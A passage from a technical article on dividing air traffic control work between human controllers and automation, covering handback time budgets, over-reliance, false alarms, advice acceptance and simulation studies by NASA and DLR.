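A turn that takes 30 seconds gives the same closest distance as an instant turn made 15 seconds after it begins. The aircraft close by 4 miles in those 15 seconds, so the first number is 33 rather than 37. To keep them 5 miles apart, the turn must begin within 51 seconds of the alert.

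All the durations below are assumptions, in seconds. The 60 seconds for understanding a whole sector is based on de Rooij et al., who report that a controller needs no more than one or two minutes to take over from a colleague at the start of a shift.

| Step | Controller already following both flights | Controller busy with other flights | Controller taking over the whole sector |
|---|---|---|---|
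| Noticing the alert | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Understanding the situation | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Deciding | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Speaking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Readback and start of turn | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Time before the turn** | **28** | **50** | **90** |
| Turning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **58** | **80** | **120** |
| **Closest distance (nautical miles)** | **6.6** | **5.1** | **2.3** |

The steps in the last column add up to exactly two minutes, but the aircraft still lose separation by a wide margin because they need time to move apart after the turn. Completing the steps within the warning time is therefore not enough. The busy controller has one second to spare. If the pilot mishears the heading and correcting it takes 10 seconds, the closest distance falls to 4.4 miles.

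A level change can start later. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft takes 40 seconds to descend 1,000 feet, so it could start descending up to 80 seconds after the alert if the level below is free. The controller taking over the sector would still act too late.

On these assumptions, the budget rules out several ways of dividing the work:

- The machine cannot run a whole sector and return it at the two-minute alert to someone who has not been following the traffic.
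- The machine cannot return two such conflicts at once to a busy controller who solves them one after the other. The second turn would begin about 90 seconds after the alert.
- A machine that detects the conflict only at the two-minute alert cannot offer a busy controller a 20-second veto. A controller who used all of it would have about 16 seconds to understand the situation and choose another solution, instead of the 25 assumed in the table.
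- The controller cannot depend on data link if the pilot may take 40 seconds to read and answer a message. De Rooij and colleagues envisage a distant future without radio calls, which would require much faster replies for late handbacks.

The same calculation shows how much warning a handback needs. For this turn, it is the time before the turn begins plus 69 seconds. If the controller takes two minutes to understand the sector, the turn begins after 150 seconds, and the warning must come at least 3 minutes 39 seconds before the loss of separation. The four-minute limit suggested earlier for mixed conflicts would leave 21 seconds, enough to correct one misheard instruction.

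Maastricht also has an alert that can appear up to six minutes ahead, which would leave almost five minutes before the turn had to begin. The alert predicts each aircraft's path from its cleared route, or from its present track if the aircraft has left that route, so it may give much less warning if an aircraft turns unexpectedly. If nobody is following the traffic, the machine must be able to solve a conflict that appears with less than about four minutes left, because a controller could not take over in time.

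## Preventing over-reliance, missed failures and rejected advice

The time budget for a handback assumed that the controller notices an alert within ten seconds, believes it and acts on it. But controllers may stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, ignore one that keeps giving false alarms, or refuse sound advice because they would have solved the conflict differently.

| Problem | What the controller does | Design choices that may reduce it |
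|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Overlooks a conflict that the machine missed, or accepts a bad clearance | Leave the controller some flights or decisions; add a second tool that does not depend on the first |
| False alarms | Silences alerts or answers them late | Improve the predictions; set a threshold that suits the split; grade alerts by urgency |
| Rejected advice | Changes or refuses a sound clearance and solves the conflict again | Bring the advice closer to the controller's own methods; show the reasons and the alternatives |

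### When controllers stop checking

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) ran two simulator experiments to test whether experienced, fully qualified controllers over-relied on a tool that detected conflicts. The controllers worked under Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share decisions with controllers. In the first experiment the tool was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower workload with it. In the second it was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

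An imperfect tool can therefore leave a controller worse off than no tool. The controllers were capable of finding that conflict, so those with the tool had presumably stopped searching as carefully. The effect may be larger or smaller in a present-day sector, because the finding concerns one conflict and controllers do more monitoring under Free Flight than under ordinary control.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with an automated one for their attention. A controller who runs some flights while a machine runs others is in this situation, which may explain why de Rooij's controllers watched the machine's flights less closely.

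A controller who stops following the traffic is psychologically "out of the loop". Lacher and colleagues used the phrase for a person without the authority to intervene. This controller may have that authority but no longer knows which aircraft are climbing or what the machine has cleared them to do. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The more the machine does, the more it helps while it works and the more harm it does when it fails.

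General Aviation News (2009) reports that Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple simulator with four levels of automation. After the automation failed, those who had used higher levels were less able to detect collisions. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people were faster to resolve conflicts the automation missed if it had been doing less for them.

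But giving automation a smaller role does not always help. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of automated help with 192 people, whom they do not describe as controllers. One kind highlighted conflicts and near misses but left the participant to resolve the conflicts, while the other resolved conflicts itself. Each participant experienced a single failure.

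| Help provided | What failed | Participants who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Resolver | – |
| Highlighting and resolver | Resolver | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and resolver | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points more |

When the highlighting still worked, participants also noticed the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. In the head-on conflict used for the time budget, the aircraft get 6.3 miles closer in that time. When the highlighting failed, people took the absence of a highlight to mean a pair was safe. The largest rise in misses came from the tool that did the least, so a design team can't assume a tool is low-risk just because it only directs attention.

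Over-reliance also makes the controller a much weaker backup than people often calculate by multiplying the machine's miss rate by the controller's. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a machine misses 1% of conflicts and a controller working alone misses 2%. If the two worked independently, both would miss the same conflict only 0.02% of the time. If the controller relies on the machine and catches only half of what it misses, the rate is 0.5%, which is 25 times higher. The pair still misses fewer conflicts than the controller alone, so a provider might want the machine anyway.

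Short experiments may understate the problem. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, each session lasts 24 minutes and the automation malfunctions in the last eight. Controllers at work might go months without seeing a failure, so they would have much less reason to expect one.

### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because conflicts are rare. Suppose 1 pair of aircraft in 100 is in conflict, and the detector flags 95% of the conflicts and 5% of the safe pairs. Out of 10,000 pairs, 100 are in conflict and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe pairs. The share of alerts that are real is

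95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

A sector with 20 aircraft has 190 possible pairs. At these rates, about two are in conflict, and the controller sees about eleven alerts.

The provider can raise the threshold so that the detector flags a pair only when the risk looks greater. The table shows the effect, assuming that the detector gives every pair a risk score and that the scores of safe and conflicting pairs follow two bell curves of equal width.

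| Threshold | Conflicts missed, out of 100 | Safe pairs flagged, out of 9,900 | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1,485 | 6% |
| As in the example | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| High | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| Very high | 42 | 10 | 85% |

For half of its alerts to be real while still catching 95% of conflicts, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of safe aircraft pairs. That would require better predictions of where the aircraft will be, because no threshold achieves it here.

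According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), false alarms make people less willing to act on an alert, while misses make them less willing to rely on the system when it is silent. In the example, only about one unflagged pair in 1,900 is in conflict, so a controller has good reason to trust silence as well as to doubt alerts. The controller may then check alerts reluctantly and stop looking for conflicts the system has not flagged.

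Real alerts are often unnecessary too. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts at American en-route and approach facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en-route alerts, and none of those cases led to an operational error. When they did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts gave the controller no useful information, even though most were correct by the software's rules. They warned that these alerts could desensitise controllers, and wanted the FAA to make reducing them a top priority.

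Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more true ones or responded later, although they did leave more alerts unanswered overall. The study classed 45% of 495 alerts as false, with rates from 28 to 58%. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found no link between false alerts and losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert's algorithms needed no substantial change, though the system could give more help with conflicts that are hard to picture.

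This result is better evidence about the short-term alert, as American controllers used it, than a warning about what might happen. But controllers stayed safe despite the false alerts largely because they found most conflicts themselves and acted before the alert. They would lose that protection if a machine took over the search for conflicts, so the result does not show that false alarms would be harmless then.

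Controllers can also lose trust in alerts when the false alarm rate is very high. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), experts reviewed all 315 short-term alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases, the system had mistaken one aircraft for two because it failed to merge the radar position with the position the aircraft broadcast. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said false alerts increased their workload, and 27% said they inhibited them. No incident followed, but inhibiting alerts in this way would also have suppressed the two genuine ones.

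The best threshold therefore depends on whether the controller is still searching for conflicts. If so, the provider can choose a high threshold, since the controller will find many that the detector misses. If the controller has stopped looking, each miss may go unnoticed until the short-term alert sounds. A low threshold is then safer, but it produces more alerts to deal with. The machine could handle these itself by making a small, harmless change to a flight that only might be in conflict, as long as those changes don't create more work elsewhere.

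Allendoerfer and colleagues also recommend making alerts more conspicuous as a conflict becomes more urgent. An early, uncertain prediction might appear only as an unobtrusive mark beside the aircraft. Their other suggestion is a "snooze" function, which lets a controller suppress an alert until the situation meets further criteria. That would suit the 27% in the West African survey better than switching the alert off.

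### Why controllers reject sound advice

Rejected advice can take a controller more time than no advice, because the controller still has to solve the conflict after checking the proposal. Suppose a controller takes 40 seconds to solve a conflict alone and 30 seconds to check a proposal. The advice then saves time overall only if the controller accepts more than three-quarters of the proposals.

One explanation for rejection is that software and controllers solve conflicts differently. The match between their apparent strategies is called strategic conformance, and Westin's thesis *Strategic Conformance* (2017) examines it. Hilburn, Westin and Borst had tested the idea with sixteen controllers in an earlier project called MUFASA. They recorded each controller's solutions to conflicts, disguised the traffic so that the controller would not recognise it, and presented some of the controller's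 own solutions as the machine's advice. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

The disguised replay made the match exact, which is a strength of the experiment, but a provider can't build a product this way because the controller has to solve the conflict first. The European MAHALO project instead tried to predict a controller's preferred solution. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report the project's trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, of whom they could analyse 32.

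Each controller first solved six conflict situations by hand, six times each. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits in those trials, group advice followed the habits of the participants as a whole, and optimised advice ignored both and aimed for safe separation with little extra distance. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that handled routine tasks and proposed a turn for each conflict. They worked two of the earlier conflicts nine times each, once with each combination of the three kinds of advice and three amounts of explanation.

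| Result | Italy (18 controllers) | Sweden (14 controllers) |
|---|---|---|
| Separation that the optimised advice aimed for | 6.6 and 7.7 miles | 10.7 and 10.5 miles |
| Agreement, first conflict | Higher for optimised advice than for personal or group advice | Higher for personal and optimised advice than for group advice |
| Agreement, second conflict | No overall difference between kinds of advice | Higher for personal and group advice than for optimised advice |
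| Overall effect of more explanation | None | None |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. Their Swedish results partly support this, but the results for the first Italian conflict suggest the opposite. The personal advice was also less personal than intended. The project had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions but had too little data, so the researchers derived the personal models from patterns in six attempts at each situation. Most controllers had been inconsistent in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far. When the Italian controllers saw only the proposed heading for the first conflict, they rated the personal advice as less similar to their own solution than the optimised advice was.

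The clearest pattern was that controllers changed the advice more when it differed from the separation they usually kept between aircraft. In the second Italian conflict, when controllers were given the fullest explanation, the half whose usual separation was closest to the optimised advice typically left the advice unchanged. The other half typically changed the resulting separation by about 2.6 miles. Similarly, turning DJK0905 by five degrees gives a separation of 7.9 miles, but a controller who prefers 10 miles would want a turn of about seven degrees.

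A provider could let each controller set a preferred separation within approved limits, which Westin and colleagues suggest exploring. This needs much less data than a full personal model, and the controller can see and change the setting. Copying more of a controller's habits can make advice easier to accept, but advice that always matches the controller's first idea gives no second opinion when that idea is wrong.

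### Explaining the advice

Explanations are supposed to help when the machine's solution is sound but unfamiliar. MAHALO's *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls software "stupid AI" when it does something strange for no visible reason, and merely "peculiar AI" when the strange action comes with an explanation.

In the trials, however, more explanation produced no overall improvement, and the data leaned slightly towards lower agreement. Westin and colleagues think the added information helped controllers see that the advice aimed for a separation they didn't like. Controllers whose preference was close to the advice tended to respond as well or better with more explanation, while the others tended to respond worse.

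Lower agreement can be a good sign if controllers are rejecting more incorrect advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* distinguishes misuse, which is accepting incorrect advice, from disuse, which is rejecting correct advice. A good explanation should reduce both. MAHALO varied the style of the advice but not whether it was correct, so it could not measure misuse or disuse. A team that counts only acceptances could choose an explanation that makes controllers more likely to accept incorrect advice.

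British controllers did use explanations to find faults when they watched Hawk and Falcon, the prototype agents that NATS instructors had graded. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked the controllers to think aloud while a display marked the other aircraft relevant to each agent's decision. Falcon's display also showed its plans for those aircraft. Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a list of past clearances.

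In one case, the display showed that Hawk was trying to prevent a faster aircraft from catching up with a slower one. The controllers dismissed the risk because the difference in speed was only 12 knots. In another, they could not see why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but harder to interpret, because each involved many other flights. They also became more negative about an agent when it repeated a mistake, even if it kept the aircraft safely apart.

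The findings are preliminary, and the researchers do not report how many controllers took part. The participants were observers with time for discussion, unlike a controller who has 20 seconds to use a veto. The study therefore supports the claim that a display can expose poor reasoning more strongly than the claim that it would help a busy controller. Evidence for explaining learned agents is even weaker. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) proposes pictures of an agent's priorities, but leaves validation in more realistic traffic to future work.

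Controllers learn about a tool from each other as well as from its display. In *Trustworthy AI*, a study of controllers and instructors at work, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) consider this informal sharing of knowledge as important as formal training. A provider could support it by giving controllers time to compare cases where the software surprised them, and by passing those cases to the developers.

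### Showing the safe solutions

A display can show which solutions would work instead of explaining just one. The solution-space diagram used in MAHALO plots the headings and speeds available to an aircraft and colours red those that would bring it too close to another. If DJK0905 turned immediately at its present speed, with no wind, the red zone would cover turns from about two degrees towards the tail of IVB995 to nearly eight degrees the other way. A controller could see at once that a five-degree turn would keep the aircraft far enough apart only if made towards the tail.

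The diagram helps with rejected advice because a controller who dislikes the proposed turn can choose another without starting again. It could also help a controller notice a bad proposal, because its heading would lie in the red zone. The evidence for these benefits is weak. MAHALO added the diagram at its middle level of explanation and found no overall improvement in how controllers responded to the advice. The project did not test whether the diagram helped controllers catch errors.

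If the diagram and the machine's proposal use the same trajectory prediction, a wrong wind forecast can make a dangerous turn look safe in both. With two aids, Bowden's participants did worst when both failed together. A safer design would check the machine's proposals against a separate prediction, based on different flight data where possible, and show the controller where the two disagree.

### Keeping the controller active

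The most direct remedy for loss of awareness is to leave the controller with work that requires following the traffic. The studies by Sethumadhavan and by Griffiths and colleagues generally support this, since people with less automation recovered better after a failure. But Bowden's participants who resolved every conflict by hand still missed more failures when they relied on highlighting to find the conflicts. The controller's tasks therefore have to include some searching for conflicts, because choosing between solutions to a conflict the machine has found keeps a person busy without showing them the conflicts it has missed.

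Under flight-based allocation, the controller still searches among their own flights, but not necessarily among the machine's. Another option is to give the controller more to do when attention fades, as in the experiment Di Flumeri and colleagues describe in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers*. At the high level of automation, the software accepted arriving flights and solved short-term conflicts by itself. At the low level, the controller did both with help from the display.

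That help included highlighting any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it. At 480 knots, this takes about 11 seconds. A controller who spends one or two seconds on each aircraft can look at only six to eleven in that time, so in a busier sector some aircraft would always be highlighted, and the controller might learn to ignore the signal. A limit closer to the one-minute scan that controllers aim for would produce fewer interruptions.

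The low level also highlighted aircraft if the software predicted a conflict within 60 seconds. If that means 60 seconds before separation is lost, the highlighting would come too late for the head-on conflict in the time budget, where the turn must begin at least 69 seconds before the loss. A system that hands back work to restore the controller's attention should do so early, with flights that are not yet in conflict.

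## Testing a split with controllers in simulation

The time budget for a handback relied on guesses, such as ten seconds for a busy controller to notice an alert. A human-in-the-loop simulation can replace these guesses with measurements. Controllers work simulated traffic in real time at realistic displays, while pseudo-pilots answer their instructions and steer the aircraft. Such a simulation can fairly easily show that controllers can use a new tool for an hour, but showing that one division of the work is safer than another takes a more careful experimental design.

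### Designing the comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether a conflict-resolution tool should advise the controller or act unless the controller vetoes it. Both versions need the same software, display and traffic. If more aircraft have data link in the veto version, any improvement could come from the data link. The team should also test how controllers work now, since both versions might be worse.

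Each controller should work with every version, because controllers differ widely in skill and habits. They also improve with practice, so half should start with the advice and half with the veto. In *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025) kept the flight paths but changed the callsigns so that controllers would not recognise traffic they had already seen.

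The team needs to test at least two traffic levels. In moderate traffic, controllers have time to make up for a poor design, so the heavier level should be busy enough that they start to struggle with current working methods. A quiet level is also useful, because controllers are most likely to stop watching the automation when traffic is light.

Controllers should practise until their results stop improving. Otherwise the team may mistake trouble with an unfamiliar menu for a fault in the split. Ideally, all the participants are licensed for the simulated sector, and some of them dislike the idea of the split.

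The test must also include machine failures. For the veto tool, the team could make the software miss a conflict, propose a turn towards a third aircraft, stop without warning and hand back control late. Ordinary disturbances, such as a pilot misreading a clearance, should occur equally often under every split.

Separation losses are the obvious way to compare splits, but they are usually too rare. If controllers average *a* losses per run under one split and *b* under the other, the number of runs needed with each split is roughly

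7.84 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

If one split averages one loss of separation per run and another averages one every two runs, the team needs 47 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. If losses are ten times rarer under both splits, the team needs 470 runs of each.

Planted failures give more information per run. Suppose controllers catch 90% of them under one split and 60% under the other. About 32 failures with each split would be enough to detect the difference. But a controller who has seen one failure will watch for the next, so only the first is a real surprise. If each controller meets only one failure, the team needs about 64 controllers. A practical compromise is to give each controller several different failures and analyse the first one separately.

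### Choosing what to measure

| Aim | Possible measures | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Number, length and closest distance of separation losses; clearances that failed to ensure separation | Losses may be too rare to compare |
| Workload | A rating every few minutes; time spent on the radio | A controller can be busy without speaking |
| Awareness | Questions about the traffic while the simulation is paused; aircraft leaving at the wrong level | Pauses disrupt the work; a wrong level can have other causes |
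| Trust | How often controllers accept sound advice and reject bad advice | Acceptance tells the team little if all the advice is sound |
| Efficiency | Distance to the destination; fuel | A shortcut in one sector can lengthen the rest of the route |

The team should define each measure before the first run. Hunger and colleagues, for example, counted a separation loss only if the aircraft were less than 800 feet apart vertically. The minimum is 1,000 feet, but air traffic control accepts a difference of up to 200 feet between an aircraft's assigned level and the level shown on radar. The researchers also counted a loss outside the sector if the sector's controller had caused it and the next controller had no time to prevent it.

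Controllers' ratings of their own awareness are easy to collect, but controllers can feel well informed and still miss a conflict. The team should therefore compare the ratings with what controllers notice.

### NASA's first long runs

NASA's Ames Research Center tested automated separation of aircraft around 2010, when American planners expected traffic to outgrow what controllers could handle. Software on the ground would find and solve most conflicts, and controllers would deal with the exceptions. *Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, reports an experiment from this series in which researchers asked controllers which functions they would hand over.

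Six current FAA managers and four recently retired controllers worked eight en-route sectors in four three-hour runs. Traffic was two to three times the normal level, with more than 60 aircraft in a sector at some peaks. All aircraft had data link. The software detected conflicts and sent solutions by itself if they stayed within set limits. When less than three minutes remained before a loss of separation, a different program sent an emergency turn. Controllers solved whatever the software passed to them, steered aircraft around storms, kept arrivals on schedule and returned aircraft to their routes after emergency turns.

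The controllers rated this role 4.33 out of 5 for acceptability, but still issued 69% of the 7,296 clearances. Only 8% of the clearances they issued were purely to avoid conflicts, while 40% were for scheduling. Automating separation therefore left them with plenty of routine work.

After each run, the researchers asked controllers about their workload and how they would change the split. Controllers reported a low workload in 33 of 46 responses and could then name tasks they wanted back, but in about half of these cases they named none. In the rest, they most often chose control of climbs and descents, followed by urgent conflicts. When the workload was high, controllers most wanted the machine to return aircraft to their routes.

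The controllers' wish to control climbs and descents made sense. There were 42 losses of separation, or one for every 2.3 hours that a sector was open. In every case, the software had detected the conflict with less than three minutes left, or not at all. It predicted the paths of climbing and descending aircraft less accurately, so 69% of the losses involved at least one such aircraft. In about half of the losses, an emergency turn had either caused the loss or failed to prevent it.

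The controllers could not have made up for these errors by watching more carefully. They said that finding imminent conflicts without the software would have been "almost impossible" in such traffic. They also said, in all 16 responses to a question about responsibility, that a controller who intervenes in a conflict should become responsible for it, but some added conditions. One called it "a VERY grey area" if the computer left only a minute or two.

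This experiment varied the storms and the arrival schedules but kept the split the same. It showed which changes controllers wanted, without testing whether those changes would help.

### The 2012 experiment

In August 2012 the same laboratory compared four stages of automation over two weeks. *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes the full experiment. Five FAA managers each controlled one of five adjacent high-altitude sectors around Cleveland, two more acted as supervisors, and retired controllers assisted them. Each stage had a day of training, then a day with six 40-minute runs.

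| Stage | Aircraft with data link | Nominal limit per sector | What the machine did alone | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 18 aircraft | Listed predicted conflicts | 2 |
| Minimum | 25% | 22 | Also transferred equipped aircraft between sectors and sent them the new radio frequency | 6 |
| Moderate | 50% | 27 | The same as in the minimum stage | 15 |
| Maximum | All | 36 | Also solved most conflicts, sent emergency turns and returned aircraft to their routes | 2 |

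Mercer and colleagues report 25 losses in total, 60% of them in the moderate stage. They also say the baseline and maximum stages were equally safe, and another paper on the experiment reports two losses in the maximum stage. That leaves six losses in the minimum stage.

Controllers got more help in later stages. Starting in the minimum stage, they could test a clearance for conflicts before issuing it, and equipped aircraft could climb and descend on their own planned profiles. In the moderate stage, the software proposed a solution when asked and displayed headings for urgent conflicts, but the controller decided whether to use them.

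In the maximum stage, the display could show a conflict ten minutes before the loss of separation. From eight minutes before, the software could send a solution if it involved less than 90 seconds of delay, 60 degrees of turn, 2,200 feet of altitude change and 50 knots of speed change. If it found no such solution, it marked the conflict in yellow for the controller. Emergency turns appeared on the display at three minutes, and the software sent them at two.

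That last step depended on pilots answering data-link messages quickly. In the head-on conflict used for the time budget, one aircraft has to begin a 30-degree turn within 51 seconds of the two-minute point.

Controllers and software were jointly responsible for separation in this stage. Controllers would not be accountable for a loss of separation if the software had failed to detect the conflict, alert them or send an emergency turn. This was fair because they could hardly have searched 36 aircraft for conflicts themselves.

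#### Why the most automated stage did best

Controllers rated the maximum stage highest for acceptability and awareness and lowest for workload. Their average workload rating in that stage was just under 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with nearly 3 in the other stages. In the moderate stage, 40% of controllers' scores included an "unsafe" rating.

The awareness result is weaker than it looks. Controllers rated their understanding, the demand on their attention and their spare capacity, and the score was

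understanding − demand + spare capacity

If a controller rates understanding, demand and spare capacity at 4 each, the score is 4. If demand falls to 1 and spare capacity rises to 7, the score becomes 10, although the controller understands the traffic no better. The average in the maximum stage was just above 10, and some of that probably came from controllers having less to do.

The baseline and maximum stages had two losses each, which is also weak evidence that they were equally safe. With so few losses, the true rate in one stage could be more than ten times that in the other. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) attributes both losses in the maximum stage to faults in the simulation. In one, a pseudo-pilot ignored an instruction to stay at a level. In the other, the scenario put two departing aircraft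 too close together for anyone to have a fair chance of preventing the loss. Excluding the second loss is reasonable, but real pilots also fail to follow instructions, so there is less reason to exclude the first. A fair comparison would also check for similar faults behind the losses in every other stage.

The increase to 15 losses in the moderate stage is harder to attribute to chance. That stage had fewer aircraft than the maximum stage but about as many conflicts, so Mercer and colleagues suspect that controllers' own clearances created some of the conflicts. Controllers were also still responsible for all the traffic, which was 50% heavier than in the baseline, and only half the aircraft could receive clearances by data link.

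The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because traffic, data link, tools and responsibility all changed together. The stages also ran in a fixed order, chosen after participants in trial sessions had struggled to remember which rules applied in which stage, so participants had the most practice by the time they reached the most automated stage. Mercer and colleagues suggested a useful follow-up to the moderate stage, in which the software would separate the aircraft equipped with data link and controllers would handle the rest. This is flight-based allocation, which the Delft experiments later tested in another form.

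#### How differently controllers used it

Cabrall and colleagues studied individual behaviour in the maximum stage. Controllers could now block the software from sending solutions to aircraft they chose, as some participants in the earlier experiment had wanted. They did this 100 times, for an average of about two minutes each.

The controller of sector 38 intervened most. He often sent clearances before the software had started working on a conflict or even detected it. He also blocked aircraft most often and wrote that he would "never like" the emergency turns. The controller of sector 49 let the software solve most conflicts, never rated his workload above 2 and reported the minimum time pressure after every run.

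Part of the difference came from the airspace. Aircraft spent longer in sector 49 than in the others, and fewer of them were climbing or descending. Since each controller stayed in one sector, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the person from that of the sector. A later experiment could separate them by rotating controllers through the sectors.

The one fault the controllers agreed on was that the emergency program could only turn aircraft, when stopping a climb would often have been simpler. The controller of sector 59 was mostly passive even though he disapproved of several of the software's decisions. He expected that "the hardest part will be to keep the controllers engaged".

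The most automated stage does not appear to have entered service, and fourteen years later American controllers still separate aircraft themselves. The current plan closest to that stage is the third mode of Maastricht's ARGOS, in which the system would control every flight.

### One controller doing the work of two

Hunger and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) wanted to address a shortage of controllers. In autumn 2023, they tested whether one controller with six support tools could replace the usual tactical and planning controllers in an upper-airspace sector over north-west Germany.

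The tools highlighted aircraft that needed attention, accepted conflict-free requests from neighbouring sectors, listed flights by exit time and shaded areas where traffic would become dense. They also announced events with sounds and proposed new routes on request. Only the tool that accepted requests made decisions by itself.

Seven controllers from Germany and Austria, all men, worked at 40% and 80% of the sector's declared capacity, the most aircraft it may handle in a given period. The sector and system were unfamiliar, so the researchers chose 80%, assuming it would feel like full capacity in a familiar one. After a day of briefing and training, the controllers worked one-hour runs in varied order over two days. The researchers analysed 47 minutes of each run. Pseudo-pilots and neighbouring controllers introduced events such as a sick passenger, a wrong readback or an aircraft climbing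 at the wrong rate.

| Result | Two controllers, 40% | One controller, 40% | Two controllers, 80% | One controller, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Separation losses, all runs together | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Radio transmissions to pilots, seconds per run | 395 | 48 | 608 | 55 |
| Aircraft leaving at the wrong level, average per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 9.3 |

The last row uses fewer runs at 40% because the system for agreeing levels with other sectors failed in some runs. Pseudo-pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately left mistakes uncorrected, so the error rates are higher than they would be in real operations.

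The paper's title claims increased safety, but Hunger and colleagues say the difference in separation losses is not statistically significant. The difference in tools, rather than in the number of controllers, is also a likely explanation. In the single-controller runs, every aircraft could receive the main instructions by data link and reply about as fast as by voice, whereas data link replies currently take about two minutes. Hunger and colleagues call data link the main enabler. The pairs had neither this fast data link nor the tool that highlights conflicts.

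The workload results conflict. Controllers working alone answered a workload prompt after 6.6 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 seconds for those working in pairs. They might have had more spare attention, but the paired controllers may have been slower because they were talking to each other. Workload ratings collected during the runs did not differ significantly, while other questionnaires showed slightly higher workload for controllers working alone.

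Flight distances hardly changed. At 80% of capacity, aircraft flew an average of 0.2 nautical miles less with one controller. Hunger and colleagues also report that each aircraft saved 98 kilograms of fuel. Cruising airliners burn very roughly 5 to 20 kilograms per nautical mile, so the shorter distance can explain only a few kilograms of this saving.

The possible saving in staff is large. If two controllers can handle 60 aircraft an hour together, one controller at 80% of the pair's capacity would handle 48, which is 60% more than the 30 per person in a pair. But the sector would then accept 12 fewer aircraft an hour, which would not suit a provider already short of capacity. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the tools and assumes that a pair could not handle more aircraft with the same data link.

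### DIRC, the digital team member

The six tools also created extra work. Böhm, Meier and colleagues say in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* that this extra work led DLR to develop a digital controller, which issues clearances directly to the flights it can handle. The human controls the other flights and oversees the ones handled by the digital controller.

DLR calls its digital controller DIRC, for Digital Interactive Reliable Controller. It is part of LOKI, a project on collaboration between people and AI in aviation, running from April 2022 to March 2026 (Bruder, 2024). The German and Austrian service providers, EASA and the controllers' federation IFATCA also took part. In *Synergies in the Skies*, Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues (2025) want to give DIRC an understanding of the traffic and the human controller's actions comparable to the human's own.

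Böhm and colleagues used still pictures to test two displays for communicating with a machine partner, with four controllers and six other experts taking part. One display resembled the paper strips that controllers traditionally used for flight data, and the other was a second radar picture with a short explanation. Participants looked back and forth between screens 2.9 times on average with the strips and 1.2 times with the second picture, which they preferred. With either display, they missed about a third of the changes made to the main picture while they dealt with the machine.

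In this test DIRC controlled every flight above level 365. Participants liked having a clear boundary but thought it made emergencies harder to handle. In the earlier example, IVB995 climbs from 340 to 380, so control would pass to DIRC during the climb, just after the flight passed through DJK0905's level.

DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that human and digital controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's specified maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes validation exercises with European controllers at up to 125% of declared capacity, and calls the results safe and efficient. Neither announcement gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs, the share of aircraft with data link or the number of separation losses, and there does not seem to be a public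 report that does. The results did not come from the 2023 experiment, which stopped at 80% and did not include DIRC.

The claim also needs a comparison with two controllers working without DIRC. Declared capacity normally leaves some margin, so they might also manage 125% in a simulator for an hour. If they could, the result would still be useful for saving staff, but it would not show that DIRC increases what a sector can handle. "Up to" also doesn't specify whether every controller reached that level or only one did.

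### Comparing the designs

| | NASA, first long runs | NASA, 2012 | DLR, 2023 |
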